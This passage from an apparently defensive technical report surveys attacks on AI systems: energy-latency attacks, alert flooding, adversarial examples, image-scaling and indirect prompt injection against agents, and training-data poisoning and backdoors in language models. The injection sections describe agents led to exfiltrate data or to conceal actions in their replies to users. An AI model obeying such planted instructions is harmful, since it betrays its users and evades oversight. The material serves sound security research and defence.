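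### Attacks on operation, through the system and to learn about it

The NIST objectives identify the property an attack violates, but not whether the adversary is targeting the AI system itself or something reachable through it. To make that difference explicit, this report divides attacks into those on the system's operation, those that go through the system to reach something else, and those meant to learn about the system. This division is the report's own, and neither NIST nor MITRE uses it.

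An attack on operation aims to stop, slow, degrade, steer or discredit the AI system itself. Degrading a system makes its work worse in general, while steering it produces particular results that suit the adversary. Discrediting it makes people stop trusting or using it, whether or not its work has become worse.

An attack through the system uses it as a route to data, money or other machines. MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024) describes one such incident, called ShadowRay. Ray is software for running AI workloads on many machines at once, and one of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. Security scans did not report this because people still disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used the interface to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. MITRE estimates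 that this cost users almost $1 billion. The attackers wanted the computing power and had no evident interest in what the AI systems were for.

Some attacks, such as model extraction, aim to collect information about a system's model, training data or defences. They may leave the system working exactly as before.

An analyst can separate the first two by asking whether the adversary would still attack the AI system if there were an easier route to the same data or money. A thief would take the easier route, but someone who wants the system to fail would still attack it. The answer can differ between steps of one attack path. A spammer might probe a spam filter to learn about it, steer it into accepting an email, and then use the attachment to reach the internal network. The analyst should therefore record the immediate goal of each step as well as the final goal.

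The table compares this arrangement with the NIST objectives and related techniques in ATLAS.

| Adversary's goal | Example with the spam filter | NIST objective | Related ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A flood of mail crashes the scoring program | Availability | Denial of AI Service |
| Slow | Emails that take minutes to score delay everyone's mail | Availability | Denial of AI Service, Cost Harvesting |
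| Degrade | Poisoned training data cause errors in all kinds of mail | Availability | Training Data Poisoning, Erode AI Model Integrity |
| Steer | The filter hides rival bids | Integrity | Training Data Poisoning, Evade AI Model |
| Discredit | Staff find so many customers' letters in the spam folder that they switch the filter off | No single objective | Erode AI Model Integrity, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |
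| Reach something else through the system | An accepted email gives an intruder a foothold on the network | Privacy or misuse, if the taxonomy covers it at all | External Harms |
| Learn about the system | An outsider works out the word scores | Privacy | Extract AI Model |

The terms in the last two columns do not always agree. General degradation of a model counts as an availability attack in the NIST taxonomy, but the corresponding ATLAS technique has "integrity" in its name. A team that sorts its findings by these terms alone could file the same attack under both availability and integrity.

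### The Impact tactic in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS groups adversaries' techniques by tactic, which is the purpose a step serves. The Impact tactic covers attempts to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" AI systems and data. This is close to the definition of an attack on operation, and it is especially helpful that it covers confidence, which the three classic security goals don't include.

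In practice, MITRE uses the Impact tactic more broadly, as the last step of many kinds of attack. In one case study, researchers attacked an agent, a system in which a language model can take actions such as searching a database. They had built the agent with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Their crafted prompt led the agent to run a search that executed their own code. MITRE files the resulting compromise of the host machine under Impact, although the researchers used the AI system to reach that machine.

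In another case, according to MITRE, the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million queries to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and trained their own models on the responses. MITRE also lists this theft of Claude's capabilities under Impact, as a form of external harm. The tactic therefore covers attacks meant to learn about a system too, and an analyst cannot tell from an Impact label whether the system itself was the target.

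Users of the catalogue add further variation. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, part of the threat model of a project that builds AI agents, includes an attacker who runs arbitrary commands on a user's computer. It lists this threat under the technique Erode AI Model Integrity, which MITRE describes as degrading a model's performance until people lose confidence in it. The threat and the technique have little in common except the tactic. ATLAS labels help readers find related cases, but a threat model should also describe the harm in plain words.

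### Energy-latency attacks

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that need an unusual amount of computation, so that each query uses more energy, takes longer or costs more money. The output can still be correct, and Kiribuchi and colleagues contrast the attack with evasion, which aims to produce a wrong output.

A latency attack is possible wherever the amount of computation a system does depends on the content of its input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds this property in many systems that predate language models. Some networks, for example, stop early when they are confident of an answer, so an adversary can make them do more computation by keeping their confidence low. An object detector compares overlapping candidates before it outputs a result, so an image that produces thousands of candidates takes longer to process.

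Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the first inputs of this kind, which they called sponge examples, in 2021. Their method increased the size of the activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network. Some processors save energy by skipping calculations with zeros, and sponge examples leave them fewer to skip. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that sponge examples increased energy use and delay by up to 6,000 times in real translation services. That figure is the most extreme result and comes from an earlier generation of systems. *Chatter Attack* (2026) notes that the early methods do not apply directly to today's large language models, which generate their output one token at a time. Researchers studying these models have mostly tried to make them produce longer outputs.

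Reasoning models offer more scope for this because they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. A short question with a short answer can still produce thousands of tokens in between. A simple version of the cost model in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) treats all tokens as equally expensive:

cost of a query ≈ cost per token × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

The adversary tries to increase the number of reasoning tokens. The formula understates the computation needed for very long outputs, because each new token takes longer to produce when more text precedes it. Models sometimes write too much even without an adversary. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that produce long, repetitive reasoning when asked to add 2 and 3.

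Adversaries with quite different capabilities can exploit this tendency. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* require only query access. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, these prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries.

An attack called OverThink requires resource control instead. The adversary hides unrelated reasoning problems in public content, and a model that reads the content for a user works on them before answering the user's question. The same survey gives a maximum increase of 46 times for problems written without regard to the user's question and 7.8 times for those tailored to it. These maximums are not comparable with the *ReasoningBomb* average. The answers remained correct in context, so a user would have little reason to complain.

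*BadThink* (2025) describes a backdoor, which requires the adversary to influence what the model learns. On a model with 32 billion parameters, an ordinary response of about 300 tokens took 5 to 10 seconds and used around 0.005 kWh. When the prompt contained the trigger, the response grew to about 10,000 tokens, took 3 to 5 minutes and used around 0.13 kWh, 26 times as much energy. The energy figures are estimates based on running time and average power. The extra energy is trivial for one query, but 10,000 triggered queries would use about 1,300 kWh instead of 50.

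The attacks also differ in the knowledge they need. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks as requiring only black-box access, and Kiribuchi and colleagues note that a public interface may be enough. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) assumes full access to the model when composing the input, but the resulting inputs also worked on other models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports a more modest result: prompts composed on a base model made versions fine-tuned from it write about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as usual. Composing one such prompt took less than three minutes on a single high-end processor, and the adversary could then reuse it. A company that fine-tunes a public model thus gives adversaries some useful knowledge even if it keeps its own version secret.

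*Excessive Reasoning Attack* distinguishes two kinds of victim. A malicious user can slow down a shared service for everyone else, or an innocent user may receive an unexpectedly large bill after their automated system reads a stranger's document. Blocking suspicious accounts helps only in the first case, because in the second the query comes from a legitimate customer.

Agents make the problem worse because they also spend money outside the model. MITRE describes injected instructions that make an agent call paid services unnecessarily, repeat a task many times, or keep delegating work to itself. A limit on the length of each response would not stop an agent that produces thousands of short ones. The adversary may also target software around the model. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) presents an attack on the serving framework, the program that divides processors and memory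 among many users' requests.

Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend that defenders end any query that exceeds a limit on time or energy, and MITRE adds limits on an agent's steps, tool calls and spending. These limits cap the resources an attack can use but do not always stop it. An adversary can still block a task by planting a document that makes an assistant reach its limit, so that the user gets an error instead of a summary. A low limit also interrupts legitimate work on hard problems. Organisations should therefore monitor the number of tokens per response, since checking whether answers are correct would miss attacks such as OverThink and BadThink.

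Some energy-latency attacks may not be attacks on availability, although the NIST taxonomy classifies them that way. A cloud service may rent more machines automatically, so that all users still get prompt answers while the owner's costs rise. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* covers this situation and separates it from resource hijacking, in which adversaries use the victim's computers for their own purposes, as in ShadowRay. Under NIST's definition, availability suffers only when users have to wait or the owner can no longer afford the service. The queries look the same whether the adversary wants to force the service to close, which is an attack on operation, or only wants its owner to lose money.

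### The detector that operators switch off

A hypothetical company has a network intrusion detector that produces about 20 false alarms a day. Its analysts can investigate 60 alerts a day, so they check every one. An outsider then starts sending traffic that resembles an attack, which adds 180 alarms a day. The analysts can investigate only 60 of about 200. If they choose at random, they have roughly a 30% chance of investigating a real intrusion. After a few weeks they decide the detector is broken and switch it off, which reduces the chance to zero.

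The adversary has defeated the detector even though the alerts arrived on time, no data leaked, and nobody changed the model's parameters. The detector would still do as well as before on its original test data.

Whether this counts as an attack on availability depends on the definition. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on availability as behaviour that keeps legitimate users from a model's outputs or features. By that definition, availability was unaffected until the analysts themselves cut off access. The NIST definition includes "reliable" access, which could perhaps cover alerts that are too numerous to use. Pauling and colleagues go further and treat attacks on a model's quality and consistency as attacks on availability, since an erratic model may become useless. They also observe that a stream of false positives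 can strain a detection system and reduce its performance, although in the company's case the analysts are overloaded before the computers are.

Integrity seems a better fit when the adversary floods the analysts with false alarms, because the detector's wrong outputs then serve the adversary's purpose. But the alarms can also be correct. The outsider could repeatedly scan the company's network for open connections, which is a real sign of hostile interest even if the scans lead nowhere. The detector would be right to report every scan, so its integrity would be intact, yet the analysts would be just as overwhelmed.

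ATLAS comes closer with its technique Spamming AI System with Chaff Data. MITRE describes input that increases the number of detections and makes analysts waste time on incorrect results. The entry also covers floods of minor events or of agent actions that need human approval, and these events and actions may be genuine. If a company requires human approval for an agent's risky actions, a reviewer who receives hundreds of harmless requests may begin to approve them without reading. MITRE rates the technique as "feasible", not "demonstrated" or "realized", so the example rests more on reasoning than on a record of such attacks.

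The definitions differ partly because an adversary's goal may concern the model, the operator or the mission. A prankster may only want the model to raise false alarms. A rival manufacturer wants the operators to lose confidence in the product and buy another. A burglar or spy wants the company to fail in its mission, protecting its network, on the night of the break-in. All three could send the same traffic. MITRE's definition of Impact allows for the burglar or spy by including the use of these techniques as cover for a breach of confidentiality.

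It is more useful to reserve "integrity" for wrong outputs and altered data, and to record discrediting as a separate goal. The term could be extended to the whole arrangement of detector, analysts and purpose, and Vassilev and colleagues give some support for this by noting that "system" may refer to the wider organisation in which people use the technology. But if the system is broad enough, almost any successful attack interferes with its purpose. A stolen model and a crashed server both harm the mission, so the term would no longer help an analyst tell one attack from another.

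The distinction affects which defences are worth adopting. Retraining the detector on the adversary's traffic may reduce false alarms, but it would not help against genuine scans. Grouping similar alerts would help the analysts with both. A rule against switching off the detector without a replacement would protect the mission even after the analysts had lost patience with the detector. To find out whether these defences work, the company would have to measure both how often the model is right and how many real or simulated intrusions the analysts investigate in time.

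## Data inputs during use

Data inputs are usually the easiest part of an AI system for an outsider to reach. A spammer needs only an email address to send the spam filter an input, and a vandal can change what the cameras of passing cars capture by putting a sticker on a road sign. Some organisations keep these inputs for later training, but an adversary can do harm through an input even if the model never learns from it.

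### The path to the model

In a car's driver-assistance system, software resizes the camera's image before the model processes it, and may combine it with readings from other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An assistant that summarises email often has no sensor. Its software extracts the text of an email and its attachments, then assembles the context, which is everything the language model receives for one task. The context contains the system prompt, the request and the email, and may include other documents that the application has looked up.

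| Step | In the car | In the email assistant | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Road sign | Text and images from senders and websites | Alter the scene |
| Sensor | Camera, lidar | Usually none | Blind the sensor or send it false signals |
| Preprocessing | Resizing the image | Extracting text, resizing attached images | Exploit the conversion so that the model receives something a person never saw |
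| Digital input | Pixel values | Words or parts of words | Perturb the values |
| Context assembly | Combining readings from several sensors | Combining prompt, request, email and documents | Plant content that the software will include |

An error near the start of this path can affect everything after it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*. They note that the planning software relies on accurate perception, and the steering and brakes rely on the plan. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces one such failure. False lidar signals hide an obstacle. Because the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors, the planning software treats the road as clear, and the car hits the obstacle. This happens only if the adversary keeps up the deception almost continuously while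 the car is close, so briefly fooling a sensor may have no effect on the car.

### Altered signs and deceived sensors

Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers made a model misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Such altered objects have to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

Most experiments with road signs used research models rather than cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models from leading US brands. They designed stickers using publicly available models and tested whether these made the cars miss stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car. The overall success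 rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An attack that did work could succeed every time.

One likely reason for the gap is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an adversary who wants to hide a sign has to prevent detection throughout the approach. If a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the stickers work 90% of the time, they hide it for the whole approach with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps an adversary who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Even if a fake sign works only 10% of the time, the car will detect it at least once in ten chances with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Wang and colleagues found that the apparent success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less once they took memory into account, even when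 the adversary knew everything about the model. An analyst who looks only at how often a model misreads pictures of signs could badly misjudge the danger on the road.

An adversary can also attack the sensor directly instead of altering the scene. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) distinguishes lidar spoofing, in which injected laser pulses create false objects or remove real ones, from jamming, in which a strong laser blinds the sensor. Cameras are similarly vulnerable because they can detect infrared patterns that people cannot see. Most known lidar spoofing attacks require specialised equipment and a clear line of sight, according to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), but some adversaries could instead use reflective materials that make objects disappear from the sensor's readings.

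### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. To turn an image of 512 × 512 pixels into one of 64 × 64, software replaces each block of 64 pixels with a single pixel. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the others, so less than 2% of the original pixels determine the small image. Other methods take a weighted average, in which some pixels still count more than others. By adjusting the pixels that count most, an adversary can make an image that looks harmless at full size but contains readable text when shrunk.

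*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this on several products. In one test, a user gave an ordinary-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's models. The scaled-down version of the image contained instructions, and the model followed them by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also depended on a default setting that let the model use a connected service without asking the user first.

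The danger depends heavily on how much the image shrinks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 images on four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction at a smaller size but not at 512 × 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64, a size they chose as a stress test, but only 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. A model that reads an instruction may still not obey it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, agents followed the hidden instructions only about 4% of the time.

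### Small changes that add up

An adversary who can set the digital values of an input may not need hidden text or a visible alteration. The reason is easiest to explain for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel in an image, by a weight and adds up the results.

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose the classifier labels an image "stop sign" if the score is above zero, and the adversary can change each feature by at most e. To lower the score as much as possible, the adversary reduces every feature that has a positive weight by e and increases every feature that has a negative weight by e. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

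largest change in score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.05 and e = 0.02, the score moves by 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.0. A stop sign with a score of 0.8 would drop to −0.2 and get the wrong label, even though no feature changed by more than 0.02.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each feature goes up or down by 0.02 at random, it adds or subtracts 0.001 from the score, and most of these contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A random change of 0.8 in the score would be about 25 standard deviations, which practically never happens. Testing a classifier on noisy images therefore reveals little about what an adversary could do. The gap widens as the number of features grows because, for weights of a given size, the worst-case change is proportional to the number of features, while the typical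 random change is proportional only to its square root.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It normally misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

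### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no single list of weights applies to every input. The gradient, which can be computed for any particular image, takes the place of the weights. It measures how much a slight change in each pixel would increase the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel's value by the same small amount, using the gradient to choose the direction that would increase the error. One network for recognising handwritten digits then misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

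Deep networks thus share the linear classifier's basic weakness. Many small, coordinated changes can have a large combined effect, even though random noise mostly cancels out. The altered images also tend to fool other networks built for the same task, so an adversary with no access to the target can compute the changes on a substitute model.

The formula for the largest change is only approximate for a deep network. One step in the worst direction is the best an adversary can do against a linear classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so later attack methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

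Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation, although the attack still works. The networks it examined were less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. A more recent proposal concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents this as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

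The method is also harder to apply outside images and sound. A spammer cannot make arbitrarily small changes to the text of an email, and someone who alters a malicious program has to make sure it still runs. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs in network security, where features depend on each other.

### Adversaries who don't compute gradients

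Some researchers doubt that gradient calculations matter outside the laboratory. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, in "Real attackers don't compute gradients", could not identify any real attacker who had used them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders have no access to the gradients of an intrusion detector in use, and that such detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions many supposedly real-world attacks because academics carried them out and it is unclear who else would want to.

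Adversaries can evade a model without computing anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that phishers had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to prosecutors, one man used wigs to get past the checks in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

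More systematic attackers can work by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. The objection that real attackers generally don't use gradients is therefore right, but it doesn't show that evasion is rare. Gradient-based tests are still useful for estimating the worst case. A company that runs a face check should also test it with wigs and printed photographs, which are cheaper and which attackers have actually used.

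### Instructions in other people's text

An adversary may only need to write a sentence to attack a language model. A well-designed conventional program can pass a customer's name to a database in a field that the database will never treat as a command. A language model has no equivalent field because it receives the whole prompt as one sequence. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize the system prompt, but the marks are part of the same sequence and the priority is only a learned tendency.

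In indirect prompt injection, an adversary plants instructions in text that an application retrieves. Any such text can be used, including web pages, emails, shared documents and the results that software tools return. The adversary does not need an account with the application or any contact with its user. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which planted text made a model hide certain sources from its answer, forward private emails to an outsider, or replace letters with lookalikes so that other software could no longer process the output. An email can also contain instructions for an assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book. Adversaries can also plant instructions in messages between agents and in content that an assistant keeps in memory.

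### Injections on public web pages

In 2026, Google investigated whether anyone was planting such text on the open web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They then used a language model to assess whether each suspicious passage was related to the page's subject, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because many articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

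The genuine injections included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finished loading, which could waste computing time as in an energy-latency attack. A few pages contained injections meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete a user's files. Google found little sophistication in these attempts and judged that the file-deletion example it examined was unlikely to work.

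Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint published evidence of such attacks in the same week. Google's search could understate the problem because the archive leaves out most social media, and a search for well-known phrases is likely to miss adversaries who avoid them. The search also could not reveal injections in private email, where an adversary can choose the victim.

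### How often agents follow them

Google's study counted planted text but did not measure how often it worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, that measured how often such attacks succeed. In each of its 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as looking for urgent emails. Participants could insert text at one place in the material the agent would read to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

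The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping software were the most vulnerable, with an average success rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for those that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for those that wrote code. These figures are for models from 2025.

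Even at a 0.5% success rate, an adversary who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. But they could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real adversaries usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that allow the agent a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

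*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models, in which indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time. The two competitions had different tasks and rules, so comparing their rates does not show whether models have improved. But the gap between indirect and direct attacks in the earlier competition suggests that developers had done more to prepare models for attacks by users than for attacks hidden in documents.

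### Input checks

An input check works best when it looks for a specific inconsistency. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for hidden text in images that tests whether an image has the same meaning at different sizes. It stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without it and rejected none of the harmless images in the test, but a substantial minority of attacks still got through. Trail of Bits recommends the simpler measure of refusing oversized images instead of shrinking them. If an application must shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. None of these measures helps against instructions that are visible at full size in a document nobody has checked.

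General detectors have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and list many published defences that failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is persuasive for an assistant with access to private data, where attackers can easily try again and again and one success can be disastrous, but it is too strong for a spam filter, whose users benefit from every unwanted message it stops. Filters are worth having for language models too, as long as the rest of the system doesn't depend on them.

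### Redundant sensors

A car can compare its sensors and treat an object as suspect if only one of them detects it. This makes it harder to deceive the car with a laser alone. But *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that sensors also disagree without an attack, for example when a camera fails in poor light or something blocks its view. If the car ignores every object that only lidar detects, it may hit a pedestrian in the dark, but accepting all of them would remove the protection that the comparison offers.

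An adversary may also feed matching false data to several sensors so that their readings agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false objects to the camera images and lidar readings of 400 recorded street scenes. The perception software accepted the false car or pedestrian as real in 85.5% of the scenes. They inserted the objects digitally, using data from real cars and pedestrians, so the experiment tests the effect of a perfect deception, not how easily someone could achieve one at the roadside. A real adversary would have to aim two devices at a moving car and coordinate them within about a tenth of a second.

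Redundancy also depends on the sensors measuring the same thing. Lidar can confirm that a sign is there, but a car normally needs its camera to read the words. An independent source, such as a map of stop signs, would be a better check on a sign altered with stickers.

### Robust training

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, this reduced the error rate on adversarial images from almost 90% to less than 20%, although the network was still very confident in its remaining errors. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training works by making a network stop using features that are useful on ordinary data but fail under small changes. That would help explain why, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, the model usually becomes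 less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of change its developers anticipated. A network that resists changes of up to 0.02 per pixel may still fail when someone covers part of the picture. Mathematical methods can guarantee that certain changes will not alter a model's answer, but only within a stated limit, and exact verification requires too much computation for large networks. Developers also train language models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This training probably contributes to the differences between models in the competition, but none of the 13 resisted every attack.

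### Separation and permissions

Adam Gavish (2026) of Google's generative AI security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the rest of the system accordingly.

One approach is to separate trusted from untrusted content more firmly than labels in a prompt can. Suppose a company wants an assistant to add meetings from incoming email to a calendar. One model reads the email but has no access to tools, and it can return only a date, a time and a room number. Ordinary software checks the format and passes the result to the component that can change the calendar. A stranger's email can then no longer add a command to delete files, but it can still supply a false date,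 because separation does not verify what the email says. Separation is also difficult to apply to open-ended tasks, such as following the instructions in a colleague's document, which cannot be reduced to three fields.

Limits on permissions reduce the damage when separation fails. For example, an assistant without permission to send email cannot forward the user's calendar to a stranger. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an input should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it. This safeguard would have interrupted the company's own attack on Gemini CLI. However, people who have to approve too many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

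Permissions also cannot prevent harm from actions the assistant needs for its normal work. In one of the competition's scenarios, a planted marketing email contained an instruction for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to do both. An assistant that has followed the planted instruction may not mention the message, so the company could have ordinary software show the employee every message the assistant has marked as read.

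## Training and retraining

One administrator may run the whole training process for the spam filter. Many more people work on a large language model before its release, and those involved at each step can change different things.

### Who can influence each step

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Developers gather raw material, such as emails or web pages | Anyone who can send an email, edit a page or run a website |
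| Labelling | People or programs attach the answers the model should learn, such as "spam" | Employees who report spam, contractors, suppliers of labelling software |
| Dataset assembly | Developers select, clean and combine the material | Curators of public datasets, engineers, owners of the websites that a dataset links to |
| Initial training | The learning algorithm computes the first parameters | Engineers and administrators directly; everyone above through the data |
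| Fine-tuning | Developers adjust a trained model with narrower data | Contractors who write or rate example answers, customers who upload data, the supplier of the original model |
| Evaluation | Developers test the model on data they have kept out of training | The people who choose the test data and the pass mark |
| Retraining | Developers or an automatic process update the model with newer data | All of these people, and anyone who uses the released model |

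Attackers can also exploit the time between the collection of training data and its assembly. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency released guidance on AI data security, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries (as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). It describes large image datasets that are lists of web addresses. If the owner of a listed site lets the domain name expire, whoever buys it can change what later users of the dataset download. Control over enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Wikipedia is also exposed because it publishes copies of its pages at known times, twice a month. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is made may get false text into it before other editors can remove it. By one estimate, up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable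 to this.

Neither method requires access to the developer's machines. An analyst who lists only employees and contractors would therefore miss these adversaries.

An adversary can hide the effects of poisoning if the test data is poisoned too. If the organisation takes its test emails from the same archive as its training emails, the poison may be in both. A filter that has learned the adversary's pattern would then score well in the evaluation for reproducing it.

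### Four kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen inputs, such as a rival's bids, and barely affects its other outputs. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In clean-label poisoning, every training example has a correct label, as with the 100 spam emails containing the word "invoice".

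| Kind | What the adversary controls | What the victim later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Enough training examples to disturb learning in general | Errors on all kinds of input |
| Targeted | Training examples that affect the chosen inputs | Good test results, and errors on those inputs |
| Backdoor | Training examples with the trigger, and usually a later input | Normal behaviour until an input contains the trigger |
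| Clean-label | The content of training examples but not their labels | Nothing wrong when checking the labels; afterwards, any of the effects above |

Clean-label poisoning overlaps with the other three because it is named for the adversary's method rather than the result. Vassilev and colleagues index it under both availability and integrity, with a separate entry for clean-label backdoors.

An owner is most likely to notice availability poisoning, since staff will complain about a filter that misfiles everything. The owner may still blame a software update or a change in the mail. Targeted and backdoor poisoning can stay hidden as long as the owner measures only average accuracy.

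### Backdoors and their triggers

Suppose an adversary wants the spam filter to accept any email with a certain odd phrase in its footer. They first have to get examples into the training archive that associate the phrase with legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter treats ordinary email as before, and the association has no effect until someone sends a message containing the phrase. The adversary therefore needs influence over a later input as well as the training data. Targeted poisoning doesn't require this second step, since the rival will send the bid anyway.

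Tests on ordinary data miss a backdoor for the same reason. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without poisoned documents. After initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean model of the same size averaged 58.3%.

An adversary can use a backdoor by correctly predicting a later input instead of supplying it. One of the triggers in this experiment was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers. An employee's own request could activate the backdoor without the adversary sending the company anything. Such an attack is close to targeted poisoning, and checking the input for strange strings would not stop it.

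### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an adversary needs to poison a certain share of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models are safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most adversaries could plant. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

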